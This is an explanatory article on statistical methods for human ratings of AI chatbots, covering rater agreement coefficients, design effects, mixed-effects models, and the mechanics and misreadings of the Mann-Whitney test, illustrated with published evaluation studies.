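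The intraclass correlations for a single rater ranged from .087, for whether a reply was clear about the limits of an AI system, to .295 for active listening. All eight were below .40, the usual cutoff for "poor". With all items pooled, the coefficient was .269 for one psychiatrist and .525 for the average of three. By the formula above, reaching .60 would take five such psychiatrists for the pooled ratings and 16 for the item about limits.

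Krippendorff's alpha for that item was −.203. Jafari and colleagues interpret this as structured disagreement, in which others scored low when one rater scored high. This is true of the raters' overall levels, since one psychiatrist averaged 3.8 on the item and another 2.1. But the intraclass correlation was slightly positive, so their rankings of the replies had a little in common and were not opposite. A large difference in harshness is enough to make alpha negative.

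The harsher psychiatrist gave a 2 to 92% of the replies, and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the raters had different clinical philosophies, which more training would not change. They may be right, but this item also had two reasonable readings. Separate items for the reminder and the referral might have produced much better agreement, even if neither psychiatrist changed their mind.

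How much such disagreement matters depends on what the ratings are for. It matters a great deal if a company wants to label individual replies as safe or unsafe. If researchers want to know which of four models is best, and the same psychiatrists rate all four, a constant difference in harshness between the psychiatrists cancels out, but inconsistent judgments do not.

Coefficients can also be low because the rated texts are similar. If all 360 replies were about equally good, raters would have few real differences to agree about. More varied texts may have raised agreement in *T1-BENCH* (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), where six people rated 60 conversations with AI agents that carried out bookings and similar tasks, ranging from simple to complex. Krippendorff's alpha was .687 for coherence and .657 for helpfulness. Winata and colleagues call both values acceptable, although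 the second is just below the .67 that Jafari and colleagues use as a minimum.

### How kappa can be zero when nearly all ratings match

Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, used a language model to write conversations between doctors and patients, each meant to include a particular medical recommendation. Clinicians checked 1,500 of the conversations, and a second group rescored 300 of those. The two groups gave identical scores for whether the recommendation was present 97.05% of the time, but kappa was −.01.

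An invented example with similar numbers shows why. Suppose each group gives full marks to 296 of 300 conversations and marks down the other four, but no conversation is marked down by both groups. Their scores match on 292 conversations, or 97.3%. If both groups had picked their four at random, the expected agreement would have been 97.4%. Observed agreement is slightly lower, so kappa is −.01. If two of the four conversations had been the same for both groups, kappa would have been .49. Kappa is a poor summary of agreement here because two conversations can change it this much.

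The low kappa means that when one group found a fault, the other usually did not, so there is no evidence that the clinicians could reliably spot a bad conversation. The high percentage means that both groups thought nearly all the conversations were fine. The percentage matters more here because the purpose of the check was to establish that the conversations were usable.

Two other scores from Tan and colleagues show how much kappa depends on the spread of ratings. On whether the conversation gave a reasonable background for the recommendation, 86.6% of scores matched and kappa was .29. On whether anything in the conversation was clinically odd, kappa was .72. The first group gave 44.3% full marks and 55.5% half marks on that second question. If the second group used the same proportions, a kappa of .72 implies that about 86% of scores matched. The percentage would then be almost the same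 for both questions, but kappa is more than twice as high for the one with evenly spread scores.

Researchers can avoid confusion by reporting the percentage of matches, the coefficient and a table of how often each pair of scores occurred. The table also shows whether they left out any cases. Tan and colleagues compared an AI judge with clinicians on whether models had detected a recommendation. They reported a kappa of .84 but calculated it without the cases that the clinicians had scored as half right, which made up about 41% of the total and were probably the hardest to judge.

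### When twenty ratings are worth nine

Two observations are independent when they share no rater, prompt or conversation that makes them alike. Ratings often aren't independent, because a generous rater gives everything high scores, an easy prompt makes every system look good, and several people who read the same dull conversation all rate it as dull.

A Mann-Whitney test does not solve this problem. Researchers often choose it because it doesn't require normally distributed data, but it does require independent observations. Suppose a study has three ratings of each system, and all three for the new system are higher. The exact p-value is .10. If someone enters each rating five times, there are 15 ratings per system, and the p-value falls to about one in 78 million although the study contains no new information. Five ratings from the same person can also be partly redundant.

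The design effect measures the redundancy. Suppose ratings come in clusters of m, such as m ratings from each person, and any two ratings in a cluster have a correlation of ρ. This ρ is again an intraclass correlation, but now the groups are the clusters. If each rating has a variance of 1, the sum of one cluster has a variance of m, plus ρ for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by m, the variance of the sum of m independent ratings, gives:

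design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With clusters of 5 and a ρ of .3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × .3 = 2.2. Twenty ratings in four such clusters estimate an average as precisely as about 9 independent ratings (20 / 2.2). The table gives the equivalent number for other cases.

| 20 ratings in | ρ = .1 | ρ = .3 | ρ = .5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 clusters of 2 | 18 | 15 | 13 |
| 4 clusters of 5 | 14 | 9 | 7 |
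| 2 clusters of 10 | 11 | 5 | 4 |

Each additional rating from the same people helps less than the one before. With four raters and a ρ of .3, even an unlimited number of ratings gives no more information than 4 / .3, or about 13, independent ones.

### Nested and crossed designs

The design effect applies directly to nested designs, in which each cluster belongs to only one system. If four people rate only the new system and four others rate only the baseline, the new system may score higher because its raters happened to be generous. An analysis that ignores the clusters underestimates how large such chance differences can be. With a design effect of 2.2, a test that ignores the clusters and uses a nominal threshold of .05 produces false positives in about 19% of large studies in which the systems are equally good.

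In a crossed design, the same people rate both systems, or both systems answer the same prompts. A generous rater then raises both averages, and the effect cancels out. If a person's ratings of the two systems have a correlation of .3, the difference between the systems has 30% less variance than a test for independent groups assumes. That test would produce false positives only about 2% of the time, so it is conservative, but it also has less power. The study would need about 43% more raters to be as precise as it would be with a paired analysis, such as the signed-rank test.

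Even a crossed design can produce false positives when some people like the new system much more than others do, each person rates several conversations with each system, and the analysis ignores these differences in preference. A person's preference affects all of their ratings and does not cancel out.

It is unclear which case applies to EmoNews. If a few people each held several conversations with only one of the systems, the correct p-value for engagement is probably higher than the reported .090. If ten people used both systems once, a paired analysis might have given a lower one.

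In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used larger datasets to measure the effect of ignoring who gave each rating. In one dataset, 123 people each rated the safety of the same 350 conversations. The researchers repeatedly sampled these ratings to simulate a perfect model and a worse one, for which they randomly altered 30% of the ratings. They drew the raters separately for each model, so a harsh rater did not necessarily count against both. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was .045 when the simulation tracked who gave each rating, and .019 when it treated the raters of each conversation as new people.

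A second dataset contained social media comments that people had rated in batches of 20. Taking the batches into account raised the number of ratings needed for significance from 500 to 2,500 on four of eight measures. The factor of five is approximate because the researchers tested only a few sample sizes, with none between 1,000 and 2,500. They note that many public datasets omit rater identifiers, which makes this correction impossible. Recording an anonymous code for each rater takes almost no effort.

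### Random effects for raters and prompts

A mixed-effects model estimates variation between raters, prompts or conversations along with the difference between systems. In a simple version, each rating is a sum:

rating = system's average + rater effect + prompt effect + error

The rater effect is how far a person's ratings lie above or below the average, and the prompt effect is the same measure for a prompt. The model treats these as random effects, which means it treats the people in the study as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much that population varies. A random intercept lets raters differ in overall generosity. Adding a random slope lets them also differ in how much they prefer one system, which handles the exception described above. Unlike a simple paired test, the model can use data in which some people rated more conversations than others.

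In *Evaluating AI Counseling in Japanese* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2025), fifteen counseling experts gave 162 sets of ratings to conversations between three AI counselors and six types of simulated client. The analysis included a random intercept for each rater, to account for some raters being more generous than others. Across the five outcomes, the standard deviation was .47 to .68 points for the rater intercepts and .81 to .88 for the remaining error. Differences in generosity therefore made up roughly a fifth to two-fifths of the variance that the counselors and client types did not explain. On four of the outcomes, a counselor with a one-sentence instruction scored about 0.8 to 1.2 points lower than the two counselors with detailed instructions.

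The model had no random effect for the conversation. There were only 18 combinations of counselor and client, with an average of nine ratings each. If a counselor produced one poor conversation that received nine low ratings, the analysis would treat them as nine independent pieces of evidence against that counselor. The large differences might well survive a stricter analysis, but their uncertainty is probably greater than Kiuchi and colleagues report.

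Fifteen raters are enough for a rough estimate of how much raters vary, but three or four are not. Suppose researchers knew each rater's generosity exactly and only had to estimate its standard deviation in the wider population of raters. With 15 raters, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.7 to 1.6 times the estimate. With four it would run from 0.6 to 3.7 times, and with three from 0.5 to 6.3 times. In practice the estimate is less certain, because researchers must estimate each rater's generosity too. With so few raters, software often estimates the variation between them as exactly zero, and the model then treats ratings from the same rater as independent.

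A team with three raters can instead estimate a separate fixed adjustment for each rater. This removes differences in generosity without assuming anything about other raters, but the result applies only to those three. The same difficulty arises with three or four prompts.

### Seventeen therapists and seven chatbots

In small studies, it can be hard to tell what the observations are. For *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025) wrote two scenarios in which a person describes a problem over five or six messages. Therapists and chatbots replied to the same messages. Two researchers coded the replies for techniques such as reassurance or asking for more detail. The study used Mann-Whitney tests to compare how often therapists and chatbots used each technique.

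Each U value is based on 17 therapists, seven chatbots and two scenarios. The abstract mentions three chatbots, but those are the ones whose replies the therapists read and commented on. Three chatbots would give only 17 × 3 = 51 pairs, and U cannot exceed the number of pairs, yet one reported U is 55. The reported p-values fit 17 × 7 = 119 pairs.

Therapists asked for more detail 6.6 times on average and chatbots 3.4 times (U = 9, p = .001). Chatbots made 7.4 suggestions on average, compared with 3.0 for therapists (U = 12.5, p = .003). Chatbots also gave more reassurance, psychological information and affirmation, with p-values between .02 and .045.

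The seven chatbots may not be seven independent observations. Three were general assistants, two were AI companions and two were platforms for user-made characters. Scholich and colleagues note that the three assistants behaved similarly, which is why they showed the therapists only one of them. If chatbots of the same type had a correlation of .5, the seven would be equivalent to about four independent ones. In a rough recalculation on that assumption, the results for asking and suggesting remain significant, with p-values of about .01 and .02, but the other three p-values rise above .05.

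Having only two scenarios is a separate limitation. Every therapist and chatbot answered both, so the design is crossed and the comparison is fair for those two problems. But two scenarios provide very little information about how much the difference between therapists and chatbots varies from one problem to another, and no test on these counts can add more.

### More conversations or more raters per conversation

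A team that can collect 40 ratings of a system could get one rating for each of 40 conversations or four ratings for each of ten. Suppose 30% of the variance in ratings comes from differences between conversations and every rating comes from a different person. The design effect formula applies again, with the conversation as the cluster. Forty conversations with one rating each give as much information as 40 independent ratings, 20 conversations with two each as much as 31, and ten with four each as much as 21. More conversations are therefore better if the number of ratings is the only limit.

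*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) supports this with real ratings. It tested how often repeated evaluations would rank systems the same way. For the same total number of ratings, rankings were consistently more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings per document on half as many documents.

Some recent work instead recommends collecting more ratings per text, even if that means using fewer texts. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for a fixed total number of ratings, as many as 100 per text could give more reproducible results than fewer. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) found that the smallest sufficient total was often 1,000 ratings or fewer, nearly always with more than ten per text.

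These studies instead compare models by how well their ratings match those of a human population, including how much people disagree. Estimating that disagreement requires many ratings of each text. The later simulations by Pandita and colleagues show that the best number of ratings per text can vary widely with the measure, even within one dataset. For the social media comments in batches, one rating per comment was best for four measures based on the most common rating. For three measures that compare the full distribution of ratings, the best number was between 10 and 40. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) also notes that the best allocation depends on the objective.

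A study like EmoNews compares two systems' average ratings, so the argument for more conversations applies to it. But a live conversation usually costs more than an extra rating. If ρ is the share of variance between conversations, the most efficient number of raters per conversation is approximately:

√((cost of a conversation / cost of a rating) × (1 − ρ) / ρ)

Suppose a conversation takes 20 minutes to collect, an outside rater needs five minutes to read and score it, and ρ is .3. The formula then gives about three raters per conversation. In ten hours, a team could collect 24 conversations with one rating each, or 17 with three ratings each. The 17 conversations would be equivalent to about 32 independent ratings, compared with 24 for the first option. If raters agreed closely, ρ would be higher and extra raters would add less information. If they agreed as poorly as the three psychiatrists,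 the formula would give more than three raters.

Ideally, researchers estimate the ρ in this formula from a pilot study in which several people rate the same conversations. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, describes generalizability theory, in which researchers estimate how much variance comes from each source and then calculate how many raters and test questions they need. A large study can save money by collecting second ratings for only part of its sample, as Tan and colleagues did with 300 of their 1,500 conversations. The same fraction of twenty conversations would be four, which is too few to estimate agreement, so a small study needs a second rater for every conversation.

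## How the Mann-Whitney test works

A team can compare its two systems once it has one score per conversation. Matsuura and colleagues did this with the Mann-Whitney test, which uses only the order of the scores.

The chemist Frank Wilcoxon introduced the test in 1945 as a quick way to judge whether two sets of measurements differ, since ranks are easy to add up by hand. His article included a table of exact probabilities for two equal groups of 5 to 10 measurements. Two years later, *On a Test of Whether one of Two Random Variables* (Mann and Whitney, 1947) proposed an equivalent statistic, U, and tabulated it for groups of up to eight. *The Two-sample Rank-sum Test* (Berry, Mielke and Johnston, 2012) describes six versions of the test from 1945 to 1952, including one that statisticians overlooked in a Rhodesian agricultural journal.

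The Mann-Whitney test also appears in papers and software as the Wilcoxon rank-sum test or the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test, and the p-value is the same under any of these names. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is a different test, for paired scores.

### From ratings to U

Suppose four people rate system A 2, 3, 3 and 4, and four others rate system B 3, 4, 5 and 5. The test first ranks all eight ratings together from lowest to highest. Equal ratings each get the average of the positions they occupy.

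| Rating | From A | From B | Positions | Shared rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 5, 6 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 7, 8 | 7.5 |

The ranks for A add up to 1 + 3 + 3 + 5.5 = 12.5, and those for B to 3 + 5.5 + 7.5 + 7.5 = 23.5. To turn a group's rank sum into U, subtract the smallest sum that a group of that size could have:

U = rank sum − n(n + 1)/2

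With four ratings, the smallest possible rank sum is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. Subtracting 10 from each group's rank sum gives a U of 13.5 for B and 2.5 for A. If four ratings are ranked only among themselves, their ranks always add up to 10, so anything above that comes from ranking above ratings in the other group.

Counting pairs gives the same answer. B's 3 is higher than A's 2 and ties with both of A's 3s, for 2 points. B's 4 is higher than three of A's ratings and ties with one, for 3.5 points. Each of B's two 5s is higher than all four of A's ratings, for 8 points. The total is U = 13.5, out of a possible 16. If B's two 5s were 50s, U would still be 13.5.

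The two U values always add up to the number of pairs, so readers need to know which system a published U belongs to. Matsuura and colleagues don't say, but they report a U of 1.5 for appropriate emotion, where the new system scored much higher, so that U must be the baseline's. If their U for engagement is also the baseline's, the new system won 72.5 of 100 pairs on that measure.

### Exact p-values

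A system could easily win 13.5 of 16 pairs by luck. If the two systems' ratings come from the same distribution, any four of the eight ratings are equally likely to be B's, and there are 70 ways to choose those four. The exact p-value is the share of these 70 choices in which U is at least as far from its midpoint, 8, as the observed value. This calculation assumes that the ratings are independent.

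A regrouping favors B at least as strongly as the data do if A's rank sum is 12.5 or less. For that, A must have the 2 and at least two of the three 3s. A can have all three 3s, which happens in one way, or two 3s and one of the two 4s, which happens in 3 × 2 = 6 ways, for a total of seven regroupings. Another seven favor A at least as strongly, so the two-sided p-value is 14/70 = .20.

The number of ratings limits how small p can get. Without ties, the most extreme result is that every rating of one system is higher than every rating of the other. For each system, only one regrouping puts all its ratings above the other's, so with n ratings per system the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2 / C(2n, n), where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n ratings from 2n.

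| Ratings per system | Regroupings | Smallest two-sided p | Pairs one system must win for p < .05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | .10 | impossible |
| 4 | 70 | .029 | 16 of 16 |
| 5 | 252 | .008 | 23 of 25 |
| 10 | 184,756 | .00001 | 77 of 100 |

A study with three ratings per system cannot produce a significant result, however much better one system is. With four ratings per system, the result is not significant if even one pair of ratings, one from each system, goes in the wrong direction. For a given total number of ratings, unequal groups make significance harder to reach. If only two conversations used the baseline, at least eight would have to use the new system before p could fall below .05, and if only one used the baseline, at least 40 would.

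Nobody could list 184,756 regroupings by hand in 1947. Mann and Whitney found a shortcut that builds the counts for large groups from those for smaller ones. Suppose there are no ties, and look at the highest rating. If it belongs to B, it beats all of A's ratings and adds their number to B's U. If it belongs to A, it adds nothing. Removing it leaves a smaller problem of the same kind. The number of arrangements with a given U is therefore:

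count(a, b, U) = count(a, b − 1, U − a) + count(a − 1, b, U)

Here a and b are the numbers of ratings from A and B. For example, with two ratings each and U = 2, both terms on the right are 1, and the two arrangements are ABBA and BAAB.

### The normal approximation

As the groups grow, the distribution of U across regroupings approaches a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Mann and Whitney found it almost normal with eight per group. Researchers can then calculate p from only the mean and standard deviation of U, which Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *U test* gives for data without ties:

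mean = ab/2

standard deviation = √(ab(N + 1)/12)

N is the total number of ratings, a + b. For ten conversations per system, the mean is 50 and the standard deviation is √175 ≈ 13.23.

Two corrections improve the normal approximation. One is the continuity correction, which moves U half a point toward its mean because U changes in whole-number steps when there are no ties, whereas the normal distribution is continuous. The engagement result in EmoNews was U = 27.5, which is 22.5 below the mean. The correction reduces this distance to 22, or 1.66 standard deviations, which gives p = .096.

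The published value is .090, and the difference comes from ties. Equal ratings share ranks, which makes the ranks less spread out, so U varies less from one regrouping to another. The tie correction replaces N + 1 in the standard deviation with:

N + 1 − (sum of t³ − t) / (N(N − 1))

Each t is the number of ratings in one set of equal ratings. The U in EmoNews isn't a whole number, so there must be some ties between the systems. If its twenty engagement scores formed five sets of four equal scores, each set would add 4³ − 4 = 60, for a total of 300. The standard deviation would fall to 12.98, and p would be .090. Matsuura and colleagues don't publish the individual scores, so the real pattern may differ, but a moderate number of ties is enough to explain the gap.

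They don't name their software either, but it very probably applied the continuity correction. Their p-value for consistency of responses was .968 with U = 51, and the approximation gives at most .94 without the correction.

For very small samples with ties, the approximation can be far off even with both corrections. In the example with four ratings per system, it gives p = .13, while the exact value is .20. The continuity correction is too small here because it is meant for steps of one in U. With these ties, the next possible value of A's rank sum above 12.5 is 14.5, a step of two. Correcting by half of that step would give .18.

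### What R and SciPy do by default

Two researchers can get different p-values from the same ratings because their software used different methods. SciPy, a widely used Python library, calculates an exact p-value by default only if at least one group has eight or fewer values and there are no ties. Otherwise it uses the normal approximation with both corrections. Researchers can request the exact method, but SciPy then calculates the p-value as if there were no ties, without warning. When there are ties and a group has fewer than about ten values, SciPy's documentation suggests a permutation test, which repeats the calculation over regroupings of the actual data.

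The statistics program R calculates an exact p-value by default when each group has fewer than 50 values, according to R Project's *Wilcoxon Rank Sum and Signed Rank Tests*. Before version 4.6.0, R switched to the approximation and printed a warning if the data had ties. Version 4.6.0 counts the regroupings even when there are ties, as in the example with 70. *What's New in R 4.6.0?* (Hyde, 2026) listed that version for release on April 24, 2026. In 2025, both programs would therefore have used the approximation by default for the EmoNews engagement scores.

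The change can move a p-value noticeably. Automated checks published by CRAN (2025), the archive that distributes R packages, compared the old and new output for a package of statistics exercises. On two sets of tied data, p fell from .018 to .015 and from .035 to .026. The approximation gave p-values that were too high in these cases but too low for the eight ratings above, so researchers can't assume that it overestimates p.

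Older software could cause a more serious error, because SciPy 1.3.0 returned half of the two-sided p-value by default. A researcher who overlooked this would have reported .045 instead of .090 for engagement in EmoNews and called the result significant. Papers whose analyses used old versions should state whether their p-values are two-sided.

Averaging scores can also make the software count a tie as a win. Computers store most fractions only approximately, so two averages that should be equal may differ in a distant decimal place. The R Project (2026) has changed the development version of R to round values to seven significant digits before ranking them. Researchers using other software can rank the sums of the items instead, since these are whole numbers and have the same order as the averages.

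### The null hypothesis

The test's null hypothesis is that the two systems' ratings come from identical distributions, so every response option has the same probability for both systems. If this is true, each regrouping is equally likely.

The Mann-Whitney test reliably detects a difference between distributions only if the probability of superiority differs from one half, meaning that a random rating from one system tends to beat a random rating from the other. Suppose every user gives system A a 3, while half of system B's users give it a 1 and the other half a 5. A developer would want to know that half the users hated system B, but B wins half of all pairs, so U tends to be close to its midpoint. Collecting more ratings would not help, because even among very large studies, only about 14% would give a significant result.

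Grendár (2025), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, argues that textbooks should state the null hypothesis as the probability of superiority being one half. Grendár simulated 10,000 studies in which both groups had the same mean but one had a standard deviation 30 times larger. When values from the two groups were paired, each group had the higher value in almost exactly half the pairs, on average. Grendár also cites a 1951 proof by David van Dantzig that the test reliably detects a difference as samples grow only if the probability of superiority is not one half.

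This correctly describes what the test can detect, but the usual p-values don't fit the proposed null hypothesis. In the example with 1s and 5s, the probability of superiority is one half, so under Grendár's definition every significant result is a false positive, and the rate should be 5%, not 14%. *Randomization Inference* (2024) likewise treats the test as exact for testing whether two distributions are identical, but not for drawing conclusions about the probability of superiority. Grendár accepts that the standard formula assumes identical distributions and proposes a different one. *Psychologists should use Brunner-Munzel's instead of Mann-Whitney's U test* (Karch, 2021) recommends the Brunner-Munzel test, which also adjusts for unequal spreads.

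When a paper reports a significant result from the ordinary test, the safest conclusion is that the two distributions differ. U shows which system won more pairs in the sample. It is usually reasonable to conclude that the same system would win more pairs among all users, but the test does not guarantee a 5% error rate for that conclusion when the spreads differ.

### Why it is not a test of means

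Matsuura and colleagues write that they "test differences in mean scores" with the Mann-Whitney test. The system with the higher mean usually, but not always, has the higher score in more pairs.

Suppose system A gets a 4 in all twenty of its conversations, while system B gets fourteen 5s and six 1s. B wins 280 of the 400 pairs, and the exact p-value is .016, so the test favors B. But B's mean is 3.8 and A's is 4.0. A 1 is three points below a 4 and a 5 is only one point above it, but the test ignores the size of the difference. If a 1 means that the assistant gave dangerous advice, most people would prefer A. A researcher who reported B's advantage as a significant difference "in mean scores" would have the direction wrong.

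On the emotion item in EmoNews, by contrast, the new system had the higher average and also won 98.5 of 100 pairs. For engagement, the p-value of .090 is based on the order of the scores, while Cohen's d in the same row of the paper's results is based on the difference between their means.

### Why it is not a test of medians

Many textbooks describe the Mann-Whitney test as a comparison of medians, and *Fundamentals of Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Dental Clinical Research*, a recent tutorial, still does. The median is the middle value when the ratings are in order, or the average of the middle two.

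Karch uses an imaginary therapy to show that a significant Mann-Whitney result does not imply different medians. In the control group, 40% of patients do not improve and 60% improve slightly. In the therapy group, 60% improve slightly and 40% lose all their symptoms. The median is "slight improvement" in both groups, but a random therapy patient does better than a random control patient 64% of the time and never does worse. With ten patients per group in these proportions, the exact p-value is .010.

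The opposite mistake is to conclude from the equal medians that the therapy made no difference. This mistake is easy to make with five-point items because there are few possible medians. Two systems can both have a median of 4 even if one gets many more 5s.

The test does compare medians if the distributions differ only by a shift, meaning that they have the same shape but one lies a fixed distance higher, as *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies* explains. The means then differ by the same amount as the medians, so a significant result is evidence about both. This may be roughly true of response times or word counts, but it is hardly ever true of a five-point item. If some users give the baseline a 5, shifting all the ratings up by one point would produce some 6s, which the scale doesn't allow.

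Some software also estimates the size of the shift as the median of all the differences between a rating from one group and a rating from the other. Researchers often report this estimate as a difference in medians, which R's documentation calls "a common misconception". For the eight ratings in the first example, the medians of A and B are 3 and 4.5, which differ by 1.5, but the median of the 16 pairwise differences is 1.

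### Three systems that beat each other in a circle

Comparing pairs has a strange consequence when there are more than two systems. Suppose three chatbots get these ratings:

| System | Ratings | Mean | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ten 3s | 3.0 | beats B in 60 of 100 pairs |
| B | six 2s and four 5s | 3.2 | beats C in 64 of 100 pairs |
| C | four 1s and six 4s | 2.8 | beats A in 60 of 100 pairs |

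A beats B whenever B gets a 2, and C beats A whenever C gets a 4. B beats C whenever B gets a 5, and also when B gets a 2 and C gets a 1. No system is best, because each one loses to another.

Ten ratings per system are too few for any of these results to be significant. With 100 ratings per system in the same proportions, all three would be significant, with p-values of about .008 for A against B and for C against A, and below .001 for B against C. The circle is therefore not due to chance, and more data would not remove it.

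This matters for a team that tests each new version of a chatbot only against the previous one. Version 2 can beat version 1 and version 3 can beat version 2, yet version 3 can lose to version 1. The team would only find this out by comparing versions 1 and 3 directly. Comparing means can't produce such a circle, but it assumes that the steps between response options are equal. In the table, B has the highest mean, but it would fall behind A if the step from 2 to 3 were twice as large as each of the other steps.

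A circle is impossible if the systems have a consistent order across the whole range of ratings. For a five-point item, this means that, of any two systems, the better one has at least as large a share of 5s, of 4s and 5s together, and so on down the scale. Mann and Whitney designed the test to detect this kind of difference. A team can check for a consistent order by tabulating how often each system received each rating.

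## Whether a small sample calls for a rank test

Matsuura and colleagues chose the Mann-Whitney test because they had only ten conversations per system. The usual argument for this choice is that ratings are ordinal and not normally distributed, whereas the main alternative, the t-test, compares means and assumes normal data. Averages of large samples are close to normal whatever the data look like, but ten ratings are too few to rely on this or to check for normality. On this argument, researchers should compare ranks instead.

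Many textbooks teach some version of the rule that a small sample calls for a rank test. Meek, Ozgur and Dunning (2007), in *Comparison of the t vs. Wilcoxon Signed-Rank Test for Likert Scale Data*, found several business textbooks that recommended a rank test for small ordinal samples, and one that ruled out the t-test for ordinal data at any sample size. *A Comparison of Parametric and Non-Parametric Methods Applied to a Likert Scale* gives the same rule and notes that people have disputed it for decades.

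In EmoNews, the choice of test makes almost no difference. The t-test divides the difference between two means by an estimate of how much that difference varies by chance:

t = (difference between means) / (pooled standard deviation × √(1/a + 1/b))

Here a and b are the numbers of ratings for the two systems. Cohen's d uses the same pooled standard deviation, so with ten ratings per system t is simply d × √5. If Matsuura and colleagues calculated d in the usual way, their published values give these results:

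| Outcome | Mann-Whitney p | t-test p |
|---|---|---|
| RAG evaluation | .580 | .51 |
| Task achievement 1 | .558 | .65 |
| Task achievement 2 | .968 | .88 |
| Speech emotion appropriateness | < .001 | < .001 |
| Engagement | .090 | .08 |
| Number of turns | .073 | .08 |

### Whether the ratings have to be normal

If both systems' ratings are normally distributed with equal variance, the t statistic follows a known distribution exactly, even in tiny samples. That is why textbooks list normality as an assumption. But the p-value is accurate whenever t roughly follows this distribution, which can happen even when the ratings are far from normal.

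According to the central limit theorem, averages approach a normal distribution as samples grow. They approach it more slowly when the data are skewed or have extreme outliers. Average incomes need large samples because one person can earn a thousand times as much as another, whereas answers on a five-point item can differ by at most four points. Skew also matters less in a comparison than in a single average. If two groups of equal size come from the same skewed distribution, the skew cancels out when one mean is subtracted from the other.

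What remains is mostly excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, which is 0 for a normal distribution. For the difference between two means of ten ratings, excess kurtosis is one-twentieth of its value for single ratings. A fairly even spread of answers might have an excess kurtosis of −0.9, which shrinks to about −0.04. If 90% of the answers are 5s, it can be around 14, which shrinks only to 0.7. Ten ratings per system are therefore enough for the t-test in the first case, but not clearly enough in the second.

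There is no need to check five-point ratings for normality, because they take only five values and are never normal. A normality test on ten ratings will often miss this, and a test on ten thousand will always detect it, so the result depends more on the sample size than on whether the t-test is safe. Karch advises against using a normality test to choose the main test, because the preliminary check changes the error rates of the test that follows. The clinical database study with 14 professionals used a normality test in this way.

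### Simulations of the two tests

If the data really are normal, the rank test is only slightly worse. Statisticians compare tests by their asymptotic relative efficiency, the ratio of the sample sizes that they need for the same power when samples are large and differences small. For two distributions that differ only by a shift, the efficiency of the rank test relative to the t-test is:

efficiency = 12σ² × (∫ f(x)² dx)²

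Here f is the density of the distribution and σ is its standard deviation. For a normal distribution the integral is 1/(2σ√π), so the efficiency is 3/π, or about .955. The rank test with 100 ratings is therefore as good as the t-test with about 95. The signed-rank test for paired scores has the same efficiency. For that test, Meek and colleagues also cite an efficiency of 1.0 for a uniform distribution, more than 1 for most other non-normal distributions, and at least .864 for any distribution.

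These figures are for large samples of continuous data, so they may not hold for ten ratings on a five-point item. The most direct evidence for that case is in *Five-Point Likert Items* by de Winter and Dodou (2010). They defined 14 distributions of answers, ranging from 90% of answers at 5 to a nearly even split between 1 and 5. For each combination of distributions, they drew 10,000 pairs of samples and ran both tests.

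With ten ratings per system, neither test produced many false positives, even when the ratings were furthest from normal. When there was no true difference between the systems, the t-test gave a significant result in 0.8% to 5.3% of the simulated studies, depending on the distribution, and the rank test in 0.9% to 5.4%. The rates were lowest for the distribution in which 90% of the ratings were 5s.

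For most pairs of different distributions, the power of the two tests differed by less than five percentage points. Some exceptions favored the rank test and others the t-test. When 80% of one system's ratings were 1s and the other had a flatter distribution, the rank test had a power of 73% and the t-test 65%. When one system got mostly 4s and 5s and the other's ratings were split between 1 and 5, the rank test had a power of 31% and the t-test 52%.

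The tests did not converge with more data. With 200 ratings per system, the rank test had a power of 91% in one comparison and the t-test only 29%. Neither test was wrong, because the t-test compares means, and these were close, at 3.70 and 3.54. The rank test is sensitive to how often a random rating from one distribution beats a random rating from the other, which the first did 59% of the time.

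In *Parametric methods outperformed non-parametric methods in comparisons of discrete numerical variables*, Fagerland, Sandvik and Mowinckel (2011) simulated outcomes with three to six possible values, such as the number of times a patient visits a clinic, and repeated each setting 100,000 times. With ten patients per group and four possible values, the rank test detected differences in means about 10% less often than the t-test.

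They also counted a result as a false positive whenever the two means were equal, even if the distributions had different shapes. By this standard, the false-positive rate fell outside 4% to 6% in 34% of settings for the rank test and 31% for the ordinary t-test. Judging the rank test by means makes no difference in these simulations, because the distributions with equal means and different shapes were uniform, bell-shaped and U-shaped around the same midpoint, so the probability of superiority was also one half. De Winter and Dodou found lower error rates because they tested false positives only with two samples from the same distribution.

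Simsek (2023), in *The power and type I error of Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney, Welch's t*, recommends the rank test for small samples, especially when the groups are unequal in size. With 15 ratings per system, the rank test's average power was .540 and the t-test's was .532, a difference too small to favor either. With 6 ratings of one system and 24 of the other, the difference was much larger, with the rank test at .550 and the t-test at .435.

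That second comparison is doubtful. Thirty ratings split 6 to 24 estimate a difference between systems about as precisely as 19 ratings split evenly, so any reasonable test should lose power. The t-test did, but the rank test's power rose slightly. The reason may be in the published code, which calculates power with formulas instead of counting significant results. It uses the actual group sizes for the t-test but calls a function named "WMWssp_maximize" for the rank test. If that function assumes the best possible split, as its name suggests, the rank test's advantage in unequal groups is an artifact of the code.

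### When one system's ratings are more spread out

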